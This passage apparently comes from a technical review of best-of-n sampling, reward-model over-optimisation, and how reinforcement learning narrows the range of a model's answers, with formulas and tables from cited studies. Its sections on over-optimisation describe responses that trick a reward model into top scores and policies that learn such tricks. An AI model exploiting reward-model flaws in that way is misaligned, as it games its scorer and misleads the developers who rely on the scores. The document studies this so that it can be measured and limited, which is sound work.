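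The formula appears in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and later papers commonly treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. With δ at one in a million and n = 16, that is less than 0.0005. The formula is therefore accurate for long free text, but it can be far too high for short answers.

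The table gives divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The third column gives the kept response's average score in standard deviations above the model's mean, assuming scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the highest possible chance, n/(n + 1), that the kept response outscores a single new response.

| n | Bound on divergence | Expected best score | Highest win rate |
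|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 98.5% |
| 128 | 3.86 | 2.59 | 99.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 99.9% |

Going from one candidate to 16 adds 1.77 standard deviations. The next 112 candidates add only 0.83.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) used the same normal approximation to predict how much selection could repair the damage done by watermarking. Watermarking hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of candidates from one to three. The gain in reward is the figure in the third column times the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, so a model whose candidates all get the same score gains nothing. One of the watermarks made the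 model write the same text every time it saw a given prompt, so Verma and colleagues had to restore some randomness before selection could have any effect.

Best-of-n sampling cannot move far from the original model without drawing a very large number of candidates. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to go that far. But best-of-n seems to need less divergence to reach the same reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, human judges found similar quality in best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, but the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also found that reinforcement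 learning used far more divergence. This suggests that best-of-n preserves more of the model's range for the same reward, but it does not prove it, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

### Variety among the candidates and variety in what users see

The candidates are ordinary samples from the model, so best-of-n sampling doesn't change how much they vary. A search program that can use several candidates gets all of this variety. A user who sees only the selected response gets less, by an amount that depends on the kind of variety.

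If a response's score is unrelated to its probability, selection lowers sequence entropy by roughly the KL divergence, or about 2.6 bits for n = 16. A paragraph can easily have a hundred bits of entropy, mostly in its wording, so n-gram measures would barely change. But an even choice among four holiday destinations has only 2 bits of entropy, and selection can remove nearly all of it.

Suppose a model recommends Lisbon half the time and Rome the other half. Scores vary with the wording and are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for Rome and from 0.1 to 1.1 for Lisbon. Rome's share of the kept responses is then very close to ½ · 0.95^n when n is at least 4.

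| n | Candidates recommending Rome | Kept responses recommending Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% |
| 16 | 50% | 22% |
| 64 | 50% | 2% |

A small but consistent difference in score is enough to give nearly everyone the same answer, even though best-of-n sampling multiplies each response's probability by at most n.

Few studies have measured how varied the responses kept by best-of-n sampling are. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of variety across prompts with best-of-16, but they did not test how much repeated outputs for the same prompt vary. Verma and colleagues also measured variety only across prompts, using the type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words).

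| Watermark and sampling | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, one sample | 0.1000 | 0.1201 |
| Gumbel, best of 2 | 0.1034 | 0.1132 |
| KGW, one sample | 0.1025 | 0.1230 |
| KGW, best of 2 | 0.1056 | 0.1184 |

The ratio rose by about 3% for Llama and fell by 4 to 6% for Phi-3, so they found no systematic loss of vocabulary.

This is weak evidence that selection preserves diversity. Choosing between two candidates is the mildest selection possible, and every output was watermarked, which also changes word choice. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, so a change in length could produce differences of this size. Most importantly, much of the vocabulary comes from the subjects of the prompts, so the ratio would hardly change if the model recommended Lisbon to everyone who asked about holidays. Verma and colleagues argue that variety across prompts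 is what users experience, but this doesn't account for the many people who send the same prompt.

### The coverage theorem

Selection can only return something the model has written. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a theorem by comparing the sampled model with a target policy, such as an expert who usually solves the task. Their coverage profile at level M is

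Cov_M = the share of the target's responses that the sampled model makes at least M times less likely than the target does.

Despite the name, a low value is good. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose Cov_M is at most one half. Then with

n ≥ 2M · log(1/ε)

candidates, the average reward of best-of-n is at most Cov_M + ε below the target's. For example, if the model makes 5% of the expert's responses at least 100 times rarer than the expert does, 921 candidates are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the expert's success rate (M = 100, ε = 0.01).

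The number comes from a thought experiment in which we accept each candidate with probability π_target/(M · π_ref) and ignore any response for which this ratio would be 1 or more. The accepted responses follow the target distribution, excluding the responses ignored because the model gives them too little probability relative to the target. If the ignored responses hold at most half of the target's probability, each candidate has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance, so the chance that all n fail is at most e^(−n/(2M)). Setting this bound equal to ε gives the formula. Best-of-n doesn't need to carry out this procedure, because it returns the best candidate, which is at least as good as any accepted one.

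Coverage is also necessary for best-of-n to match the target on every task. For any model, target and n, Chen and colleagues construct a task on which best-of-n falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2n. The task rewards only the responses that the model makes at least 2n times rarer than the target does. The target produces such a response with probability Cov_2n, while n draws from the model have at most half that probability of including one. Poor coverage can matter less on other tasks, because a model that never writes the expert's proof may still write a different good one.

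Selection can replace a better policy if the model already writes that policy's responses, only less often. Responses that are ten times rarer need about ten times as many draws, while a hundredfold gain in precision (lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001) only doubles n. But if preference training has made some good responses a million times rarer, no practical number of candidates will recover them.

A model can have poor coverage even though it fits its training data well on average. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the examples and the opposite rule in the other 10%, but the model could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. Its KL divergence from the data fell throughout training, but its coverage improved at first and then got worse, because probability shifted from the rare kind of path to the common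 kind. The best checkpoint for best-of-n came partway through training, when the model still gave both kinds a reasonable probability.

### Over-optimisation as n grows

The theorem assumes that the system selects by the true reward. But a reward model makes mistakes, and the highest of many scores is likely to be too high. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

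Ordinary noise in the reward model's scores makes selection less effective but not harmful. If true quality and the scoring error are both normal and equally variable, on average half of any lead in score reflects a real difference in quality, so the top-scoring response of 16 is still better on average than the top-scoring response of 4. Quality falls only if the reward model misjudges the top-scoring responses more severely than this. Suppose it judges every response perfectly except for one in 1,000, which contains a trick that always earns the top score but has a true quality 2 standard deviations below average.

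| n | Chance that a trick response wins | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.07 |
| 128 | 12.0% | 2.04 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.07 |

The benefit of more candidates grows slowly while the risk grows almost in proportion to n, so quality peaks and then falls.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected with a small model and recorded the large one's score. The gain over a single sample followed

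gain = d · (a − b · d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence,

and a and b depend on the small reward model. They fitted this law on n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. It implies that the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. If quality peaked at 2 nats (n = 19), the gain would be gone at 8 nats (about 8,100 candidates). Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. A larger policy gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same divergence.

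*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reward model can look accurate on average and still fail here. Suppose ε is now the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary samples. Selection multiplies no response's probability by more than n, so the average error among kept responses is at most ε · √n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.2 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 400. The paper's bound on the shortfall in true reward also has a term that falls as n grows, because good responses become more likely to appear among the candidates. In the worst case, the shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, whereas the best possible method makes it proportional to ε. Reducing ε eightfold would then reduce the shortfall fourfold instead of eightfold. On GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased for several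 models.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. They describe over-optimisation as inevitable, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising forever. A developer can therefore look for a single peak. This requires true scores for a batch of N responses, and OpenAI describes an estimator that uses that one batch to estimate true quality for every n up to N. The estimator weights each response's true score by C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where i is the response's rank by reward model score, counted from the worst. This weight is the share of n-sized subsets in which the response would be chosen.

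### Softer and more cautious selection

A fixed n still applies to every prompt, including those where the reward model is unusually unreliable. Several methods therefore change the selection rule.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/λ), where r_i is the candidate's score. If three candidates score 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, ordinary best-of-n always returns the first. With λ = 0.5, the soft version returns them with probabilities of 54%, 44% and 3%, so both high-scoring candidates have a substantial chance. A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random sample from the model.

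As n grows, the distribution of the kept response approaches the RLHF optimum with β = λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, their divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. This bound is 0.09 nats for λ = 0.5 and n = 16, but reaching it with λ = 0.1 takes about 64,000 candidates. Soft selection therefore lets a developer approximate gentle RLHF without training and change its strength for each request. Like the RLHF formula, it tends to exaggerate small differences in reward when λ is small.

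Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. It has only one setting, and if scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the RLHF optimum with the same average reward.

Huang and colleagues want selection that is safe however many candidates the system draws. Their method works as follows:

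1. Draw N responses and find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r − τ)/β) equals 1. That quantity is each response's weight, and β controls the caution.
2. Draw new responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 are equally common and β = 0.2. The threshold is then 0.47, and the method returns the top three scores with probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. Ordinary best-of-16 returns the top score 97% of the time. Extra draws make the threshold more accurate but do not make the method favour the top scores more, so its accuracy on GSM8K did not fall as N increased. However, when the reward model is right, the method often fails to return the best candidate.

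*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that this is too conservative, because it rejects good responses that are only slightly unusual. Its alternative is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. If the network predicts a candidate's features badly, the candidate is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge, so the method lowers its score. On GSM8K, accuracy kept improving as n grew.

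Another option is to score each response with several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose the five models score one response 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another 3 each time. The first has the higher average, 3.4 against 3, but only because of a single high score. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting half the variance from the average, selects the second. With either rule, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. Plain averaging did over-optimise on the mislabelled data. None of these rules would catch a mistake that all five models share, which can happen because they have the same training data.

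These methods probably affect variety differently. Soft selection and Huang and colleagues' method sometimes return the second- or third-best candidate, which preserves more kinds of response. The feature predictor and the conservative ensembles still return the top-scoring candidate, and they lower the scores of responses that are unusual or that the reward models score very differently. Some of those responses may be original.

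### Compute per answer and imitation of best-of-n

Best-of-16 with 500-token responses generates 8,000 tokens to deliver 500. Serving software can generate the candidates in parallel and process the shared prompt once, so the user does not have to wait 16 times as long. Verma and colleagues attribute most of the added delay to the reward model. It processes each finished response in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, but a reward model as large as the policy needs about as much arithmetic to process a response as the policy needs to generate it.

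At large n, best-of-n sampling takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to draw and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or 42 GPU minutes per prompt, with a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters. At the same rate, best-of-16 would take about 3 GPU seconds per prompt.

Selecting in blocks takes less compute than selecting among whole responses. The system draws several continuations of a few tokens each, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. This method needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text.

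A developer can also train a model to imitate best-of-n selection, so that it no longer has to generate n samples for each prompt. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) summarises more direct methods. Sessa and colleagues minimise a divergence between the policy and the best-of-n distribution. Amini and colleagues estimate how a response's reward ranks among the model's own samples (F in the formula above) and train towards the target this defines. Two other groups build their training objectives from the best and worst candidates.

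The trained model needs one sample per answer instead of n. If the developer draws 16 candidates for each of 100,000 prompts, that is 1.6 million responses. Each later answer saves 15 samples, so the total saved matches the 1.6 million drawn after about 107,000 answers, not counting the compute used for training.

This saving comes with less varied candidates. A model that imitates the selection perfectly produces samples only as varied as the responses that selection used to keep, so in the earlier example only 22% of its samples would recommend Rome. The developer also has to fix n at training time, and the policy learns any trick that fooled the reward model. Anyone running a search program that still needs the original range of candidates has to keep the original weights.

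Bagirov and colleagues train a coding model for use with selection. They maximize the expected reward of the best of k responses, so a response contributes to the objective only if it can raise the highest reward among the k. This improved the best-of-k reward by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

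## Drawing many samples from a narrowed model

Drawing more samples from a narrowed model makes up for its lost diversity only if the answers it now gives less often are still likely enough to be sampled.

Suppose a model gives each of ten good kinds of answer 10% of the time, and training then raises one kind to 91% and cuts the other nine to 1% each. Sixteen draws contain 8.1 different kinds on average before training and 2.3 after, because most of the later draws repeat the most common kind. The trained model needs about 157 draws to average 8.1 kinds. If training had cut the nine kinds to 0.01% each, it would need about 16,000. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that the model writes each response independently of the others. Ordinary sampling therefore does nothing to avoid repeats.

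When a checker picks out correct answers, the outcome depends on the model's success rate on each problem. 256 attempts include a correct one 92% of the time if that rate is 1%, but only 2.5% of the time if it is 0.01%. Training raises the rate on most problems, so its effect on a large search depends on how many problems it pushes down to around 0.01%.

### Base models overtake trained ones

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares models trained on verifiable rewards with the same models before that training.

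| Task | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when given 128 attempts at each. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for high AIME scores, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models with one attempt but fell behind with more.

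A breakdown by problem shows how this happens. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems the 7B model solved on nearly every attempt and the number it never solved. Extra attempts help little with either group.

Six training algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a 7B model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed clearly above its base model in pass@k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training on verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already knew but does not teach it new ones.

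### Lucky guesses, choice of tasks and length of training

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that large sampling budgets can produce correct answers by chance wherever the set of possible answers is small. The base model should also benefit more from chance, because its answers vary more.

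Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. The code results are less likely to include lucky guesses, because a program can hardly pass every unit test by chance.

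Wen and colleagues, who count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, found that the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one even at large k. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) traces part of this disagreement to the prompt template. Under a template that suppresses written thinking, training greatly increased the number of problems solved with sound reasoning, as if it had undone the suppression. In the study's 100-step runs, training did not raise coverage above what the untrained model reached when allowed to think.

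Longer training did not prevent the decline in pass@256, which counts against another objection, that the training runs were too short. In Yue and colleagues' longest comparison, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder tests went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

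More training on the same problems therefore seems to make the loss worse, but choosing different problems can help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) orders the training to account for the limits of what the model can solve. This raised pass@256 above the base model's more consistently than ordinary training, which ended slightly below the base model on average.

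### Which crossings hold up, and what causes them

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, counts a crossing as real only if the trained model is significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, judged by a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once. Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because neighbouring estimates reuse the same samples.

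Of nine public checkpoints tested at the usual response lengths, only one met this standard, and narrowly. The curves for the four checkpoints from Yue and colleagues' study all crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but the difference was significant only for Qwen2.5-7B. The other three crossings may still be real. In one comparison with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, Yang estimates that the test had about a one-in-five chance of detecting a real loss. Adding problems raises that chance much more than adding samples per problem.

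Length limits also distort the comparison, because an unfinished response counts as wrong and base models write longer responses. For DeepScaleR-1.5B on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, where the base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its responses. With 16,000 tokens it ran out in 15.5% and the crossing was uncertain. With 32,000 it ran out in 5.6% and the crossing was significant.

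Yang's cleanest test used 1,060 new competition problems, 128 samples each and the 32,000-token limit.

| Trained model | Lead over its base, one attempt | Lead, 128 attempts | Where it first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | k between 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | k between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | no loss found |
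| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | no significant loss |

Crossings therefore occur in some cases but not all, and here they were small. ProRL showed one even though its developers had trained it for an unusually long time to expand what it could solve.

The loss came from a few problems. Training improved the average results on hard problems too, but the trained models never solved 2 to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but after ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. On such problems, the trained models finished their responses normally and kept giving the same wrong answer. They still failed on most of these problems when Yang started the response with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

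Yang trained four models with GRPO from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled up to 4,096 responses on each of 3,000 problems to see whether more samples would close the gap. All four fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead at every k.

Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of this is chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time. Their second experiment is stronger evidence that training on verifiable rewards can add solutions. When they updated the policy only on problems where all eight sampled responses had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A falling pass@k curve therefore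 does not prove that the model has learned nothing new.

### Changing how samples are drawn

Raising the temperature takes the least computation of any remedy because it adds none per token. At temperature 2, a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the top token at temperature 1 becomes only 100 times less likely. This happens at every position, including those where the less likely token is a mistake. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' temperature until their output entropy matched the base models', pass@k improved slightly but remained below that of the base models. A small temperature increase can still be worthwhile. On hard GSM8K problems, it gave more than half of Soft Preference Learning's gain at 128 samples.

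Other methods push the candidates apart in meaning. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, run several beam searches side by side, each of which extends a few partial responses and keeps the best. Their method, SemDiD, works as follows:

1. The first search always takes the most probable token and sets the standard for quality.
2. A small embedding network turns each partial response into a vector. Every other search gets its own direction, at right angles to the rest, and early in the response a continuation scores higher for moving that way.
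3. Later, the score depends increasingly on distance from the nearest response in another search.
4. The algorithm discards any continuation whose quality, estimated from its token probabilities, falls below a set fraction of the first search's.

With 25 responses per question, SemDiD raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.2 on MMLU-Pro+. Both are multiple-choice tests, where spreading answers over the options raises that share even without better reasoning. SemDiD also needs extra computation to embed partial responses during generation and explore several continuations for each response it keeps.

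PoolDPP, the method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, generates a pool of N responses, then picks K of them. The probability of picking a set is proportional to the squared volume that its embedding vectors span, after scaling each vector by the response's quality. For pairs of equally good responses, this probability is proportional to 1 − c², where c is the cosine similarity between the two. That value is 0.10 for a near-duplicate pair with c = 0.95 and 0.96 for a dissimilar pair with c = 0.2, so PoolDPP is about ten times as likely to pick the dissimilar pair. The computation needed for picking grows only linearly with N, but the system has to generate all N responses.

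On GSM8K, PoolDPP raised diversity and left pass@K about the same. The embeddings barely separated correct reasoning from incorrect, so choosing more varied samples did not yield more correct answers. A search program with a checker would do better testing the whole pool. PoolDPP is more useful for a person who wants to read five different suggestions.

In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) instead account for the number of draws when choosing each token. A token with probability q appears at least once in K draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. With K = 8, raising q from 0.05 to 0.10 increases this probability from 34% to 57%, while lowering q from 0.90 to 0.85 hardly changes it. Their Best-of-K sampler therefore shifts probability towards good alternatives, and a KL penalty keeps the distribution near the model's own.

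At temperature 0.9, the sampler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 53.0% to 71.6%, while running time rose from 15.8 to 16.9 seconds. The gains were largest at high temperatures, where ordinary sampling is least reliable. Much of the improvement may therefore come from correcting errors that the high temperature caused, and higher accuracy alone is not evidence that a set of samples covers more solutions.

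### Training for the best of k attempts

Ordinary training maximises pass@1, the success rate p averaged over problems. A developer who plans to draw k samples can maximise 1 − (1 − p)^k instead. By the chain rule, its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p.

The factor in front is k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, since an attempt changes the result only when the others fail. Suppose an easy problem has p = 0.9 and a hard one has p = 0.05, and each success rate is the logistic function of its own adjustable score. The size of ∇p is then p(1 − p).

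| | Easy problem, p = 0.9 | Hard problem, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of ∇p | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| Factor at k = 8 | 0.0000008 | 5.59 |
| Share of the total gradient at k = 1 | 65% | 35% |
| Share of the total gradient at k = 8 | 0.00003% | 99.99997% |

The easy problem now gets almost no weight, which removes the pressure to keep sharpening answers that are already reliable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also supports treating problems differently, because easy prompts benefit from sharpening while prompts at the edge of the model's ability need their entropy preserved. The drawback of this weighting is that it favors problems that are hard to learn from. There is a 66% chance that all eight responses to the hard problem fail, which leaves GRPO with no signal.

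For rewards with more than two values, such as the share of tests a program passes, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses. Bagirov and colleagues estimate its gradient from n sampled responses. Each response's credit is the sum of the highest rewards in all size-k subsets that contain it, divided by the total number of size-k subsets. With n = 4, k = 2 and one correct response, the correct one gets 3/6 and each wrong one gets 1/6. If three of the four are correct, every pair contains a correct response, so all four get 3/6 and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

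If the developer divided these credits by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, 3/6 and 1/6 would turn back into +1.73 and −0.58, the usual advantages for one correct response in four. With right-or-wrong rewards, the credits' only remaining effect would be to skip groups with too few failures.

Bagirov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 programming problems. The figures are the average share of tests passed by the best program.

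| Training | CodeContests: best of 1 | CodeContests: best of 128 | LiveCodeBench: best of 1 | LiveCodeBench: best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| GRPO | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Max@k | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, max@k training gained 1.7 points over GRPO at 128 samples but lost 3.1 points with one sample. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 0.8 points at 128 samples and lost 0.5 with one. These gains and losses are modest. The four other objectives of this kind in the comparison all scored below the untrained model on both tests at 128 samples.

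Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, can learn even from problems with no successes. It gives every wrong response a reward of −1 and does not subtract the group's average, so when every response in a group is wrong, training still makes those answers less likely. The method weights each problem by the expected value of k(1 − p)^(k−1), given how many of eight responses were correct. With k = 16, as in their experiments, the weights are 6.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for zero, one, two and three successes, and the method skips problems with more than three.

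They added this to a baseline that already gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

| Test | Untrained | Baseline, 20 passes | Baseline, 5 passes | With gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5; 96.2 | 76.5; 94.4 | 74.0; 96.6 | 75.6; 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5; 78.5 | 38.5; 73.7 | 36.3; 77.4 | 37.1; 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4; 80.9 | 38.9; 77.9 | 36.0; 79.4 | 37.1; 81.1 |
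| AIME 2025 | 7.4; 53.3 | 9.7; 53.3 | 9.1; 53.3 | 9.9; 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 and restored pass@256 to at least the untrained model's level. The 10-point rise on AIME amounts to three problems. Stopping training after five passes had much of the same effect in a quarter of the training length.

A developer can also prepare the model better before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on more varied solutions. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned two copies of OLMo3-7B on equal numbers of correct solutions from one pool, choosing varied approaches for the first copy and similar ones for the second. After identical reinforcement learning, the first copy's pass@8 was 16.9 points higher on types of puzzle absent from the fine-tuning data. Of the problems that only one copy solved, the first solved 1,133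 and the second solved 53. Each copy was trained only once, but varied solutions also gave better results in their experiments with other models.

### Vector Policy Optimization

Max@k training still scores every response on one scale. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use the fact that many rewards have several components, such as separate test cases for a program. Their method, VPO, trains a model to write a set of answers that make different trade-offs among these components:

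1. For each prompt, the policy writes three answers in a single response, so it can take the earlier ones into account when writing the next.
2. The checker gives each answer a list of scores, one for each component.
3. The algorithm draws random weightings of the components, with all weightings equally likely. Under each weighting, it takes the score of the best answer in the set.
4. The average of these best scores is the reward for the whole set, and GRPO updates the policy.

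Suppose a maze contains gold and diamonds. Route A collects all the gold and no diamonds, route B collects all the diamonds and no gold, and route C collects 60% of each. If both count equally, C scores 0.6 and the others 0.5, so ordinary training favours C. Under VPO, three copies of C score 0.6, while the set A, B and C scores 0.76, because A or B scores higher than C when the weights are uneven enough. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that an optimal set, if large enough, contains every kind of answer that is best under some range of weightings.

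The experiments covered four tasks: answering questions from several paragraphs (MuSiQue), solving mazes, identifying a chain of entities (EUREQA) and calling software functions (ToolRL). Each cell gives the best score among 3 answers and then among 30, under the fixed weighting used to train GRPO.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | Three answers, fixed weights | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
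| MuSiQue | 0.31; 0.42 | 0.71; 0.73 | 0.76; 0.80 | 0.60; 0.63 | 0.74; 0.83 |
| Maze | 0.34; 0.71 | 0.43; 0.43 | 0.53; 0.58 | 0.42; 0.44 | 0.51; 0.59 |
| EUREQA | 0.08; 0.15 | 0.21; 0.24 | 0.21; 0.24 | 0.21; 0.27 | 0.21; 0.28 |
| ToolRL | 0.11; 0.12 | 0.92; 0.93 | 0.94; 0.95 | 0.86; 0.91 | 0.90; 0.95 |

On every task, VPO gained more from extra answers than GRPO did. Writing three answers without the random weightings was not enough, and using the random weightings with single answers did little better than GRPO. Extra training samples do not explain the result. On MuSiQue, GRPO with three times as many responses reached 0.763 for the best of three, compared with 0.779 for VPO in the same set of runs. However, max@k training came close to VPO overall and was ahead of it at three answers on three of the four tasks.

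On LiveCodeBench, the GRPO model did better with one attempt, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of attempts increased. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises earlier programs, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the VPO model kept finding new solutions, while the GRPO model stopped improving early.

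VPO depends on rewards that conflict with each other. On UltraFeedback, five scores from a reward model rose and fell almost together, and VPO performed the same as or worse than the ordinary methods. This limits its use for chat, where a good answer often scores well on every reward.

### When to sample the base model instead

In the maze task, the untrained model was behind at five answers and roughly level at ten, but at 30 it beat every trained model, scoring 0.71 against 0.59 for VPO. On ToolRL, it reached only 0.12 with 30 answers because it rarely produced a usable function call. Sampling the base model therefore makes sense only if it already succeeds often enough and in the required format. Yang found a similar exception in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its responses and the trained versions stayed ahead through k = 128.

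For the base model to be the better choice, the search must also be large and have a reliable checker. The measured point at which the base model overtakes the trained model ranges from about ten attempts to several hundred, and with fewer attempts the trained model solves more problems. Without a checker, a reward model has to reject more wrong answers because the base model has a lower success rate, and a large n makes over-optimisation more likely. A chat user who sees only one response should get it from the trained model.

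When both models are available, a program can try each problem a few times with the trained model and pass the failures to the base model. A few attempts are enough for most of the problems the trained model can solve. This approach targets problems on which training has made the model consistently give a wrong answer. The base model would need about nine attempts on average to solve the AIME problem that the model could no longer solve after ProRL's training, but problems that the base model solves once in 200 attempts would still need hundreds. RL-REPLACE instead combines the two models within each response, but it runs both at every token.

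## The three methods compared at equal cost

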